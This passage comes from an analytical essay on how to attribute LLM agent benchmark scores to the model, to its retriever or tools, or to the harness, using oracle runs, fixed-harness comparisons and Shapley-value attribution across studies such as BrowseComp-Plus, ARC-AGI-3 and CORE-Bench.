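| GPT-5 | 55.90% | 70.12% | not reported | 23.2 / 21.7 |
| o3 | 49.28% | 63.49% | not reported | 25.9 / 24.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B, high effort | 28.67% | 42.89% | not reported | 19.5 / 18.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.04% | 28.67% | not reported | 7.4 / 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.54% | 36.14% | not reported | 11.2 / 10.2 |
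| GPT-4.1 | 14.58% | 35.42% | 93.49% | 10.4 / 8.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.49% | 10.36% | 83.25% | 0.9 / 0.9 |

GPT-4.1 rose from 14.58% with keyword search to 93.49% with the evidence supplied. Human annotators reviewed the 54 questions it still failed and confirmed that the documents were sufficient to answer them. Without this check, the remaining errors could have come from faulty labels.

### The gap between two models

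The oracle also changes how far apart the two models are.

| | GPT-4.1 | Qwen3-32B | Gap in points | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 14.58% | 3.49% | 11.09 | 4.7 |
| Qwen3-Embed-8B | 35.42% | 10.36% | 25.06 | 4.7 |
| Evidence oracle | 93.49% | 83.25% | 10.24 | 2.9 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that Qwen3-32B is nearly as good as GPT-4.1 at answering from sufficient evidence, and that its main weakness is combining reasoning with search. The results with the better retriever support this conclusion, because replacing that retriever with the oracle narrows the gap between the two models by 14.8 points. With BM25, however, the gap was 11.09 points, almost the same as with the oracle.

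The small gap with BM25 is partly a floor effect, because GPT-4.1 answers so few questions correctly that it can't be far ahead of Qwen3-32B. The odds (correct answers divided by wrong ones) are less sensitive to this. GPT-4.1's odds are 4.7 times Qwen3-32B's with either retriever and 2.9 times with the oracle, so the conclusion holds for both retrievers on this scale.

The oracle test may still overstate the difference in reading ability. On 50 questions, the evidence documents exceeded Qwen3-32B's context window, the maximum amount of text it can process. If the model had answered all 50 correctly, it would have scored 89.3% and the gap would have been 4.2 points.

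### Why the retriever doesn't get all the credit

GPT-4.1's score rises by 78.9 points in the oracle run, which removes both the retriever and the model's work of choosing queries and deciding when to stop. The rise therefore doesn't isolate the value of a perfect retriever, although Chen and colleagues present it as showing how important the retriever is.

With the same retriever, BM25, GPT-5 scored 41.3 points higher than GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1's high oracle score suggests it could read the evidence well enough, so most of the difference probably comes from how well each model found it.

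Chen and colleagues also tested the retrievers with the whole question as the query. BM25's first 100 results then contained 4.7% of the evidence documents. When GPT-5 wrote its own queries for BM25, it found 61.7% of the evidence in about 116 results per question (23.2 searches with five results each). Qwen3-32B, using the better retriever, made about one search per question and found 7.8% of the evidence, less than the 14.5% it would have found in five results by using the question itself as the query.

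*Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (Liu and Zhu, 2026) reports a similar spread among six models that all used Qwen3-Embed-8B. On average, gpt-oss-120b found 52.0% of the gold documents and GLM 5.1 found 78.7%, even though GLM 5.1 typically made fewer searches per question (14, compared with 33 for gpt-oss-120b). For five of the six models, between 52% and 64% of the wrong answers came after the model had found no gold document, and the rest came after it had found at least one.

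Some of these failures occurred because the model didn't stop searching in time. After a model found its first gold document, 58% to 74% of its later searches added no new evidence. Tongyi DeepResearch, a model trained for long searches, ended 38.0% of its attempts without an answer, mostly because search results had filled its context window. The published error shares imply that it had already found a gold document in nearly four in ten of those attempts. An evidence oracle would prevent such failures, but a better retriever might not.

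The oracle also gave the models more text from each document. The ordinary runs cut documents to 512 tokens, which removed the answer from every gold document for 13.5% of the questions. Giving GPT-4.1 a tool for opening whole documents raised its score from 35.42% to 43.61%. Part of the oracle's gain therefore comes from removing the harness's length limit, which is separate from both the model and the retriever.

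*Beyond Semantic Similarity* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a further reason not to equate finding documents with answering questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 69.0% on BrowseComp-Plus with the Qwen3-Embed-8B retriever and 80.0% when it searched the files directly with terminal commands. The terminal version solved 176 questions that the retriever version failed. The retriever had returned none of the gold documents for 34 of these questions, only some for 83, and all for 59. On those 59, a retriever with perfect recall would have given the model the same gold documents, although the model may have seen only short excerpts of them.

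### Whether the oracle score is a ceiling

Researchers often treat an oracle score as an upper bound on how much a better tool can add for the same model and prompt. This bound holds if more correct information never hurts. That condition can fail with Qwen3-32B, because a real retriever that returned short, relevant excerpts might do better than an oracle whose documents don't fit in the model's context window.

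GPT-4.1's score of 93.49% with all the evidence supplied also clearly doesn't limit what a newer model can score. *CORE* (Vuong, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 on the same 830 questions with three harnesses, all using the same index of the documents. GPT-5.4 searched for the evidence itself and scored 84.70%, 91.45% and 94.94%. The highest score's lead of 1.5 points over GPT-4.1 means little, because different models marked the answers in the two studies. Separating GPT-5.4's remaining search errors from its reading errors would take an oracle run with GPT-5.4 itself.

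Liu and Zhu used GPT-4o as the reader for their oracle, which scored 87.5%. The models they tested scored lower, by between 13.4 points (GLM 5.1) and 49.5 points (gpt-oss-120b). They note that these gaps reflect both retrieval and reading, because the oracle replaces the reader as well as the search. GLM 5.1 might score well above 87.5% if it read the oracle's documents itself, so the 13.4-point gap isn't a reliable estimate of how much better search could help it.

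*Evaluating the Search Agent in a Parallel World* (2026) tests the same models without search by giving each one all the facts needed for its questions. The models scored between 67.23% and 91.04%, and Qwen3-32B scored highest. The paper argues that a much lower score with search then suggests that the model failed to acquire the evidence. This inference is sound as long as acquiring evidence includes the model's own choice of queries.

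### Correct answers that the model doesn't use

Zhang and colleagues, who used a stub to measure the overhead of calling tools, also ran two oracles through the same interface. In OracleCalc, every tool call returned the final answer to the whole problem, whatever the model had asked for. In OracleEvidence, the tools worked normally, but the experimenters removed the distracting sentences from the problem or passages.

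| Test and model | No tool | Working tools | OracleEvidence | OracleCalc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen3-4B | 85.44% | 52.08% | 52.48% | 89.20% |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-32B | 91.40% | 75.76% | 79.72% | 93.40% |
| GSM8K, GPT-4.1-mini | 90.72% | 76.60% | 76.00% | 82.24% |
| HotpotQA, Qwen3-4B | 74.79% | 72.32% | 74.40% | 93.05% |
| HotpotQA, Qwen3-32B | 84.15% | 83.03% | 84.82% | 90.70% |
| HotpotQA, GPT-4.1-mini | 87.06% | 86.44% | 86.67% | 91.71% |

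Removing the distractions changed no score by more than 4 points, while supplying the answer raised Qwen3-4B's score on the arithmetic problems by 37 points. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is computation and the use of tools, and that distracting evidence matters less. "Computation" here has to include planning the steps and writing the expressions, because the ordinary calculator already evaluated valid expressions correctly. Supplying the answer helped mainly by sparing the model that work, so a better calculator would not produce the same gain.

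GPT-4.1-mini solved 90.72% of the arithmetic problems without a tool but only 82.24% when the tool returned the answer. So at least 8.48% of the problems were ones it solved alone but got wrong with the tool. Neither bad arithmetic nor missing information can explain these errors, so they come from how the model uses the tool interface.

Zhang and colleagues call an error an integration failure when the last tool output is correct but the model's final answer is wrong. With OracleCalc, integration failures make up 66% of Qwen3-4B's remaining errors on GSM8K and 74% of Qwen3-32B's. They don't give this breakdown for GPT-4.1-mini with the oracle. With the ordinary calculator, GPT-4.1-mini had 93 integration failures, compared with 11 for Qwen3-4B and 17 for Qwen3-32B, so its difficulty with correct outputs also occurs without the oracle.

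The oracle may still have caused some of the failures. Suppose the model calls the tool to compute 12 × 4 as the first step of a problem whose final answer is 31. The tool returns 31, the final answer, instead of 48. The model may use 31 as the product and continue calculating, or it may compute 48 itself and discard the tool's result. Either way, it can end up with a wrong answer, while a model that copies whatever the tool returns gets full marks. Telling the model that the tool returns the final answer would show how many failures come from this mismatch.

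For the same reason, an answer oracle is a poor way to compare how well models solve problems. GPT-4.1-mini led Qwen3-4B by 24.5 points with the working calculator but trailed it by 7.0 with OracleCalc. Qwen3-4B also gained the most from the oracle on HotpotQA, probably in part because the tool supplied the exact wording that the scoring required of the model.

### What the oracle gives away

An answer oracle leaks the solution by design. An evidence oracle can also leak part of it, because the experimenters chose the documents knowing the answer. If six pages are about the same person, for example, the model may be able to tell who the question is about before checking any clues.

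There is a hint of this in Liu and Zhu's oracle results. GPT-4o scored 87.5% with all the evidence documents and 87.4% with only the gold ones, so the documents that support the other clues made almost no difference. The gold documents may have contained enough to work out the answer properly, or the model may have picked the most likely name from a page it could assume was relevant. An experimenter could test this by giving the model the evidence mixed with the distractors that BrowseComp-Plus already has for each question, still without any search. A large drop in the score would mean that it had depended heavily on the oracle leaving out irrelevant documents.

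Answers memorized in training seem to matter little here, at least for the models tested so far. Vuong and colleagues found that Tongyi DeepResearch answered only 4.58% of the questions without tools. On 366 questions where some models found a gold document and others did not, Liu and Zhu found that the models that found one were right 73.8% of the time, and the others 2.2%. GPT-5.4 is newer than the original questions and may have memorized more of them, so interpreting its high scores requires running it without tools too.

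### Perfecting several parts in turn

The order of the changes matters for oracles too. Suppose a model finds the right page for 50% of questions and, independently, reads a page correctly 60% of the time. If it needs both to answer a question, it scores 30%. Perfecting the search first raises the score to 60%, and perfecting the reading then adds the other 40 points. In the opposite order, reading adds 20 points and search adds 50. Search therefore contributes either 30 or 50 points, depending on which is perfected first.

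*DocScope* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 1,124 questions about PDF documents that average 51 pages. The model has to find the right pages, mark the relevant regions, state the facts they contain and answer the question. The model does these steps itself rather than using separate tools, but correct outputs can be substituted in the same way. Four models received first the correct pages, then the correct regions as well, and finally the relevant facts written out as text.

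Supplying the correct pages raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy by 4.1 points and that of Qwen3-VL-235B, an open model, by 11.6. Adding the regions helped only slightly, and adding the facts produced the largest gain for every model. With the facts supplied, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 92.0% and the much smaller Ministral3-8B scored 78.6%, compared with 70.5% and 36.2% in the main test, where they had none of this help. The gap between them shrank from about 34 points to 13, which suggests that most of the original gap came from finding and reading the evidence.

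Feng and colleagues conclude that extracting facts is the main bottleneck. Their result shows that models miss many answers even when given the right pages and regions. But supplying the written facts also singles out the details that matter, so the gain includes selection as well as reading. If the experimenters had supplied the facts first, supplying the pages and regions afterward would have added little.

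A perfect part can also seem useless because of a fault elsewhere. If a model ignores its search results, replacing the search engine with a perfect one changes nothing. *Verify Claims, Not Scores* (2026), which applies oracles to an automated investment system, therefore records a replacement that brings no gain as "unresolved" instead of concluding that the part doesn't matter. In that system, one component generates market scenarios and passes them to another through three channels. Because some repairs work only in combination, the experiment tests every combination of repaired and unrepaired channels. Three channels require eight runs, and each additional channel doubles that number.

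## Same tools with different models, and same model with different harnesses

An oracle test keeps the model and improves a tool. Someone choosing between two models needs the opposite test, in which both models get the same tools. If *A*(*m*, *h*) is the score of model *m* in harness *h*, the two designs estimate these quantities:

- Model effect in harness *h*: *A*(new model, *h*) − *A*(old model, *h*)
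- Harness effect for model *m*: *A*(*m*, new harness) − *A*(*m*, old harness)

The harness effect is a tool effect only if the two harnesses differ in nothing but their tools.

Each estimate holds only for whatever the experimenter kept fixed. The invented scores below are for two models fixing software bugs, first with tools for searching and editing files, then with a plain command line.

| | Search and edit tools | Command line | Effect of switching to the command line |
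|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 50% | −10 |
| Model B | 45% | 70% | +25 |
| Model B's lead | −15 | +20 | +35 |

An experimenter who uses only the first toolset finds that model A is better by 15 points, while one who uses only the command line finds that model B is better by 20. Both are right about the toolset they used. The ranking reverses because the interaction of 35 points is larger than model A's 15-point lead with the first toolset.

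A reversal in two models' ranking is stronger evidence of an interaction than a lead that only shrinks. The gap can shrink just because both models score near 100%, but that ceiling alone can't put the weaker model ahead. With small samples, chance can also reverse the ranking.

### Keeping the fixed part fixed

Until recently, researchers rarely compared models using the same scaffold. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on nine benchmarks for coding, web browsing, science and customer service. It found that earlier work had tested four or more of these models with the same scaffold on only two of the nine benchmarks.

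The same name can refer to different versions of a model. Some providers change the weights behind a name without notice, and services that resell access may run versions with different numerical precision. An experimenter who wants to be sure of using the same model throughout has to run it on their own computers, which is possible only if the developer has published the weights.

Harnesses change even faster. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that five open-source coding agents each averaged between 1.5 and 18 releases a week. Two models tested a month apart with the same agent may therefore have used quite different software. Users often overlook these changes too, and usually blame the model when an agent gets worse after an update.

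### One model with two harnesses on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small turn-based games whose rules and goals the player has to work out. The score depends on how many actions the model needs compared with people, not just on the share of games it solves. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

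| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Harness effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | +35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | +39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | +45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | +59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | +80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | +61.5 |

The scores that news reports usually quote, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort levels. At maximum effort, changing the harness changes the score by 35.9 points. The higher score also cost less, $17,332 compared with $26,098.

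The Standard scores don't rise steadily with effort, since Astra did better with no reasoning than with a little. ARC Prize normally scores only one run of each configuration, so the table can't show how much of that difference is due to chance. Chance is much less likely to explain the harness effect, which is large at all six effort levels.

The two harnesses differ in what information they keep available to the model. The Standard harness uses the same minimal interface for every provider and lets the model write notes and carry them forward. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the model's developer designed for managing long tasks. For Astra, these features preserve the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and replace a long history with a shorter version (compaction).

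Neither feature is a tool in the narrow sense, because the model doesn't call it. ARC Prize also leaves code execution and web search off by default, and the moves available in each game are part of the task. The 36 points therefore come from context management rather than Astra's tools.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published before Astra's release, explains why memory matters so much in these games. The official harness of the time discarded the reasoning of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again from those each time. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages, so the model could no longer see its early moves.

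OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletion with compaction. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about one sixth as many tokens. OpenAI published no separate score for each change, so it's unclear how much each contributed to the 25-point harness effect. OpenAI also measured the history limit in tokens instead of characters, but says this made little difference because most of the text is game grids, where a character is about one token.

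### The model effect between Sol and Astra

Measuring the model effect requires running both models in the same harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. Astra's score came from the Provider Adapter and Sol's from the Standard harness. With the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, a model effect of 54.9 points.

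The widely reported gap of 92.1 points is thus the sum of 54.9 points from changing the model and 37.2 from then changing the harness (and the effort level). Changing the harness first might give a different split, but calculating it requires Sol's score with the Provider Adapter on the same games. OpenAI's figure of 38.3% can't be used for this because it comes from the public games, while ARC Prize's leaderboard uses semi-private ones. The choice of games matters, since with the same harness Sol scored 13.3% on the public set and 7.8% on the semi-private one.

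The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI compared Sol's score of 38.3% with the 30.2% scored by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. OpenAI ran Sol on the public games with its own settings, while Opus 5's score came from the official leaderboard. The 8-point lead therefore doesn't establish which model is better at these games.

### Tools that serve as memory

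In a separate ARC-AGI-3 test, ARC Prize ran Astra with PRO-LONG, a harness that lets the model execute its own code. For a maze game with guards and patrols, Astra wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict the patrols. ARC Prize describes results with PRO-LONG as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

Such tools provide memory, among other things. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* describes a harness that uses the PRO-LONG method with Claude Opus 5. The harness writes every board position to a log file, and the model searches the file with ordinary command-line tools. Strands Agents reports a score of 99.95%, compared with Opus 5's official score of 30.16%.

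That gap of nearly 70 points isn't a reliable measure of the harness's effect, because Strands Agents develops the harness and reports its own score, and it ran 25 games, the same number as the public set. Even a like-for-like comparison would not measure what code execution adds to a model with a good memory. The log file lets the model recover old observations, much as compaction does, and the model may not have had access to them in the official harness. To separate the effect of code execution from that of memory, an experimenter could add the command-line tools to a harness that already preserves reasoning and compacts the history. If the score barely changed, the tools' main contribution in the Strands harness would have been memory.

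A harness can also contain the solution to the test. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the older Claude Opus 4.6 with a hand-built harness scored 97.1% in a known game environment and 0% in an unfamiliar one. The harness's builders had evidently worked out strategies for the first game, and these didn't transfer. The harness did improve the model's performance on the first game, but much of the credit belongs to the builders.

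### Thirty-five releases of one coding agent

Ben Sghaier and colleagues used the fixed-model design to test whether harness updates improve a coding agent. They ran 35 successive releases of Alibaba's Qwen Code with one model, Qwen3-Next-80B, hosted on their own server so that nobody could change it during the study.

The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real faults in open-source Python projects. An agent solves a task if its repair passes the project's tests. The researchers chose 50 tasks that matched the full set's mix of difficulty and ran each one twice per release, for 3,500 attempts.

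The later releases used nearly twice as many tokens and tool calls, but the share of tasks solved showed no statistically significant improvement for this model and this set of tasks. Some early releases did better than later ones.

The experiment could still have missed a modest improvement. Each release had 100 attempts, so one more success added a full point, and ordinary variation between runs can move a score by several points. The researchers also stopped every attempt after 600 seconds. If a release made the model check its work more carefully, more attempts might run out of time, and users without that limit could see a gain that the experiment did not measure.

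To explain the changes in quality, the researchers compared it with 22 characteristics of each release. Releases with more new features tended to solve more tasks, with a rank correlation of 0.44. But if none of the 22 characteristics mattered and they were independent of one another, at least one would still show a correlation that strong about one time in six, so this evidence is weaker than it looks. Quality most often fell when a release changed context management or the code that communicates with the model. This agrees with the ARC-AGI-3 results, but a release usually changes several parts at once, so the correlation can't isolate the effect of any one change.

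### Three models with three scaffolds

Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, varied both the model and the scaffold. In their benchmark, CORE-Bench v1.1, an agent receives the code and data from a published study and has to reproduce a result. Each of three models attempted the 39 tasks with its developer's scaffold (Claude Code or Codex CLI), with the general-purpose OpenCode, and with CORE-Agent, which the original benchmark's developers built for it. The reasoning setting is in brackets.

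| Model | Developer's scaffold | OpenCode | CORE-Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89.7% (on) | 82.1% (on) | 82.1% (off) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.3% (adaptive) | 82.1% (off) | 100% (off) |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.9% (medium), 97.4% (high) | 84.6% (high) | 51.3% (medium) |

With CORE-Agent, Opus 4.6 leads GPT-5.4 by 48.7 points. With the other two scaffolds, GPT-5.4 is slightly ahead. The ranking reverses, as in the invented example, but only Opus 4.6's lead is large enough to rely on. GPT-5.4's lead with OpenCode is a single task, worth 2.6 points. The results show that the size of the gap depends heavily on the scaffold, but they don't establish that GPT-5.4 is ever the better model.

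The reasoning settings also vary across the table, so some differences mix the effect of the scaffold with that of reasoning. Two comparisons hold the reasoning setting fixed. At medium reasoning effort, moving GPT-5.4 from Codex CLI to CORE-Agent, its worst scaffold, lowers its score by 43.6 points, or 17 tasks. With reasoning off, moving Opus 4.6 from OpenCode to CORE-Agent, its best scaffold, raises its score by 17.9 points, or 7 tasks.

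The records of the attempts suggest that this is because CORE-Agent led the models to read answers from images of charts much more often. GPT-5.4 did this in 1% of its attempts with Codex CLI and 56% with CORE-Agent, while Opus 4.6 rose from 3% with Claude Code to 31% with CORE-Agent. Reading a chart succeeded 93% of the time after the study's code had run properly, but only about half the time when the model did it because it had abandoned the original code or given up.

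A fault in a scaffold can make one model fail a task that another model solves. In one task, the CORE-Agent scaffold had set up data links that pointed to a nonexistent folder. GPT-5.4 left the links alone, searched the web for the paper's results and submitted a figure from the wrong experiment. Opus 4.6 replaced the links with correct ones and solved the task.

A model can also get the same score with two scaffolds while solving different tasks. Opus 4.5 solved 82.1% of the 39 tasks with OpenCode and the same share with CORE-Agent, but the outcomes differed on 12 tasks, so it must have solved six only with OpenCode and six only with CORE-Agent. Nadgir and colleagues add that choosing the best scaffold for each task after the fact would give both Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 perfect scores, and infer that the scaffolds complement each other. Some of this improvement is probably luck, because the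 best of several attempts with a single scaffold would also beat the average attempt. Repeated runs with each scaffold would show how much is luck.

Nadgir and colleagues conclude that the effects of model and scaffold are "not cleanly separable". Either effect can still be measured with the other component fixed. The 43.6-point loss is a well-defined harness effect for GPT-5.4, and the 48.7-point gap is a well-defined model effect with CORE-Agent. But the results show that no single figure describes how much better one model is than another across all scaffolds.

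This study also doesn't show that scaffolds generally matter more than models. With Codex CLI held fixed, five OpenAI models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 scored between 84.6% and 97.4% at medium effort, a range of only 12.8 points, but even the lowest score left little room for a better model to improve on it. Ríos-García and colleagues paired three models with two scaffolds on scientific tasks and found that the model mattered more. The size of a harness effect depends on which harnesses the experimenter compares, and it will be large if one of them suits one of the models badly.

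### The fit between a model and its tools

The main objection to fixed-tool comparisons is that the same tools may not suit every model equally well. OpenAI trains its models to keep their earlier reasoning during a long task and to continue from a summary when the history gets too long. A harness that discards the reasoning puts these models in conditions they were not trained for. A competing model trained to rely on written notes might lose less performance, and its better fit with the harness would look like greater ability.

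Kapoor and colleagues found a pattern of this kind on Online Mind2Web, a benchmark of tasks on real websites. They used two scaffolds: BrowserUse, which controls the browser through automation software, and SeeAct, which works from screenshots. Claude models did better with BrowserUse, and OpenAI's did better with SeeAct. A leaderboard that used only one scaffold would favour one developer's models.

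Such a pattern could also have causes other than training. For example, the models differ in how well they read images, which would affect their results with screenshots whatever interface they trained on. To isolate the effect of training, a developer would have to train copies of one model with different interfaces and test each copy with every interface.

Some apparent misfits between a model and a harness are faults in the connecting software. Kapoor and colleagues sent requests to the different providers through a shared library, which at first did not support GPT-5's reasoning. Several agents also stopped working with o3 and o4-mini after OpenAI removed a setting the agents relied on. These faults affect only some models even though the harness is nominally the same, and fixing them can change a ranking without any change to the models. The Decoder reports that a dispute over ARC-AGI-3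 similarly centered on whether ARC Prize had tested OpenAI's model through an older interface that lacked features already available for Claude.

One response is to make the shared harness as simple as possible. ARC Prize does this because it wants its benchmark to measure the model's general intelligence, not the ingenuity of the people who built a system around it. The hand-built harness that scored 97.1% in one game and 0% in another supports this concern. So does a scaffold that Kapoor and colleagues had to exclude because its prompt contained examples from the benchmark.

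But a simple harness isn't necessarily neutral. Discarding a model's reasoning after every move is a design decision, and it affected Sol's score far more than many tools would. Simple or general scaffolds can also understate what models can do. Kapoor and colleagues compared their general-purpose scaffold with two specialised ones. CORE-Agent beat the general scaffold in 9 of 12 runs on an earlier version of CORE-Bench, and SWE-Agent beat it in 11 of 12 on software faults. The general scaffold was cheaper in 20 of the 24 comparisons, so someone with a fixed budget might still prefer it.

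Another response is to test each model with the harness that suits it best. OpenAI recommends the settings it uses in its own products, because they match how people use the model. OpenAI has an interest in the higher score, but its argument is sound for customers who will use those products. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, partly agrees. According to The Decoder, he considers general-purpose settings fair if they weren't developed for the benchmark and are available to all customers, but he doesn't consider harnesses built to solve the benchmark fair. He acknowledged that different settings create "a potential parity issue" between providers, which he finds acceptable if testers clearly report the settings and costs.

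Chollet's rule excludes harnesses that contain the answers, but doesn't ensure that every developer has put the same effort into choosing settings. Picking the best of several harnesses also inflates the score. Nadgir and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 at medium effort with four limits on how many helper agents could work at once. It scored 94.9% with a limit of one, 97.4% with three, 92.3% with six and 97.4% with nine. The scores show no clear trend and differ by at most two tasks, so the differences may be due to chance. A developer who tried all four limits and published the best score would report 97.4%, while a competitor who tried only one might report less.

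Which model wins can depend on which of the two approaches is used. In the invented example, model A wins by 15 points if both models use the search and edit tools, but model B wins by 10 if each uses its better toolset. A company whose software supports only the search and edit tools should choose model A, and one that can change its tools should choose model B.

ARC Prize now reports both kinds of result, labeled separately. This is the most informative of the three approaches because it shows readers how much a model's score depends on its provider's features, but it works only if every model in a comparison has both scores. ARC Prize's *Results* table for November 2026 lists only one ARC-AGI-3 score for each entry, with GPT-5.6 at 7.78% and GPT-6 at 99.95%. A reader who subtracts one from the other repeats the mistake that The Next Web described.

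### Whether stronger models lose less in a generic harness

ARC Prize believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve ARC-AGI-3 with the Standard harness. If so, the harness effect on this benchmark should shrink to almost nothing as models improve. This would also weaken the objection about fit, because a capable enough model could adapt to whatever tools it received.

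The comparison between Sol and Astra is inconclusive. Both figures below are for maximum effort, but Sol's comes from OpenAI's test on the public games and Astra's comes from ARC Prize's test on the semi-private ones.

| Model | Generic harness | Developer's context features | Points lost in the generic harness | Share of the score kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.3% | 38.3% | 25.0 | 35% |
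| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 | 64% |

Astra lost more points than Sol but kept a larger share of its score. Anyone who claims that stronger models lose less therefore has to specify whether they mean points or share of the original score. Sol started with only 38.3 points, so it could not have lost many more points than Astra did.

On CORE-Bench, Opus 4.5 solved three fewer tasks with the general-purpose OpenCode scaffold than with its developer's scaffold, and the newer Opus 4.6 solved four fewer. GPT-5.4, the highest scorer with its developer's scaffold, solved five fewer at high effort. These differences are too small to show that stronger models lose more from the switch, but they don't support the claim that stronger models lose less. The results with CORE-Agent don't consistently support that claim either. Opus 4.6 solved every task with it and Opus 4.5 failed seven, but GPT-5.4,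 which did better than Opus 4.5 with the other scaffolds, failed 19.

There is better evidence that more reasoning can partly make up for a poor harness. As Astra's reasoning effort rose from low to maximum, its score rose from 17.5% to 62.7% with the Standard harness and stayed between 98% and 100% with the Provider Adapter, so the gap between the harnesses shrank by more than half. With the Standard harness, the model had to rederive conclusions that the Provider Adapter would have preserved, and it succeeded more often with more reasoning. But even at maximum effort, it scored 34 points lower with the Standard harness than with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning.

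A proper test of the claim would run several generations of models with both harnesses on the same games. By November 2026, ARC Prize listed six entries with scores above 96%, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Their Standard scores would show whether the newest models still depend on their providers' features. The older models would also need new runs with the Provider Adapter, so that the harness effect could be compared across generations.

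## Crossing models with tools and dividing the credit

A full factorial design runs every model with every toolset. It includes both of the fixed-part designs, since each row of the results holds the model fixed while the tools vary, and each column holds the tools fixed while the model varies. It also provides all the runs needed to measure how model and tools interact and to divide a gain between them.

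The main obstacle is the number of runs, which multiplies with every new factor. Dong, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SkillBuffBench*, plan to cross 11 models with four harnesses, three levels of access to reusable instructions called Skills, and memory switched on or off. That makes 264 combinations, and running four research tasks three times under each takes 3,168 runs. They have not yet published results. In their design, each task specifies its own tools, and every harness connects the model to those same tools. This rule is useful because, without it, a harness with many built-in tools might seem to gain little from Skills only because its models didn't need them.

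### Two orders and their average

In an invented example with two models and one tool, the weak model scores 20% alone and 50% with the tool, and the strong model scores 60% alone and 70% with the tool. How the 50-point gain from 20% to 70% is divided between the model and the tool depends on whether the stronger model or the tool is introduced first.

| Order of the changes | Credit to the tool | Credit to the model |
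|---|---|---|
| Tool first | 50 − 20 = 30 | 70 − 50 = 20 |
| Model first | 70 − 60 = 10 | 60 − 20 = 40 |
| Average of the two orders (Shapley value) | 20 | 30 |

The same averaging works for any number of components. If *v*(*S*) is the score with the set of components *S* in place, and there are *n* components in all, component *i* receives

φ<sub>*i*</sub> = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ],

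where the sum runs over every set *S* that doesn't contain *i*. The first bracket is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the components in *S* come before *i*. The second is what *i* then adds.

Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that only this rule meets four conditions. The credits add up to the whole gain. A component that never changes the score gets no credit. Two components that add the same amount to every combination of the others get equal credit. A component's credit for the average score across tasks equals the average of its credits for each task.

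A rule that always adds the tool first meets every condition except equal treatment. Equal treatment forces the averaging, and it is a choice about fairness that no experiment can test. If a company already owns the strong model and is considering the tool, the model comes first, and the tool is worth 10 points. The Shapley value of 20 isn't a prediction of what either model would gain from the tool or lose without it.

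The credits also depend on what counts as one component. Suppose the tool consists of two programs that are useless separately, such as a search engine and a page reader. Counting them separately gives three components, which can be added in six orders. In four of these, the model is added before at least one of the programs and raises the score by 40 points. In the other two, it is added last and raises the score by 20. The model's average credit therefore rises from 30 to 33.3 points, though no score has changed.

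Even so, the rule handles redundant tools better than adding or removing them one at a time does. If either of two interchangeable search engines can add the same 20 points, the rule credits each engine with 10.

### All combinations of five components

*More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) tested all 32 combinations of five harness parts: tool use, planning, memory, structured reasoning and reflection. Every part except tool use is a block of instructions in the prompt, such as a request to check each step. The main tests used Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on 100 HotpotQA questions and 100 GSM8K arithmetic problems. The HotpotQA score is F1, which measures word overlap between an answer and the reference on a scale from 0 to 1.

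| Component | Shapley value, HotpotQA (F1) | Shapley value, GSM8K (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| Tool use | +0.177 | +0.194 |
| Structured reasoning | +0.028 | +0.023 |
| Reflection | +0.004 | +0.065 |
| Memory | −0.016 | +0.015 |
| Planning | −0.029 | −0.057 |

Liu reports that tool use captures 70% of the scaffold's total value on HotpotQA. That percentage is tool use's contribution to F1, 0.177, divided by the sum of the absolute contributions of all five components. But the five components together raise F1 by only 0.163, from 0.047 to 0.210, so tool use contributes about 109% of the net gain, and the other four together lower F1 slightly. A third calculation, from the 32 published scores, attributes 86% of the variance among the combinations to the presence of the tool. All three percentages are correct, but they are shares of different quantities, so readers can't interpret a share of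 credit unless the author names the quantity.

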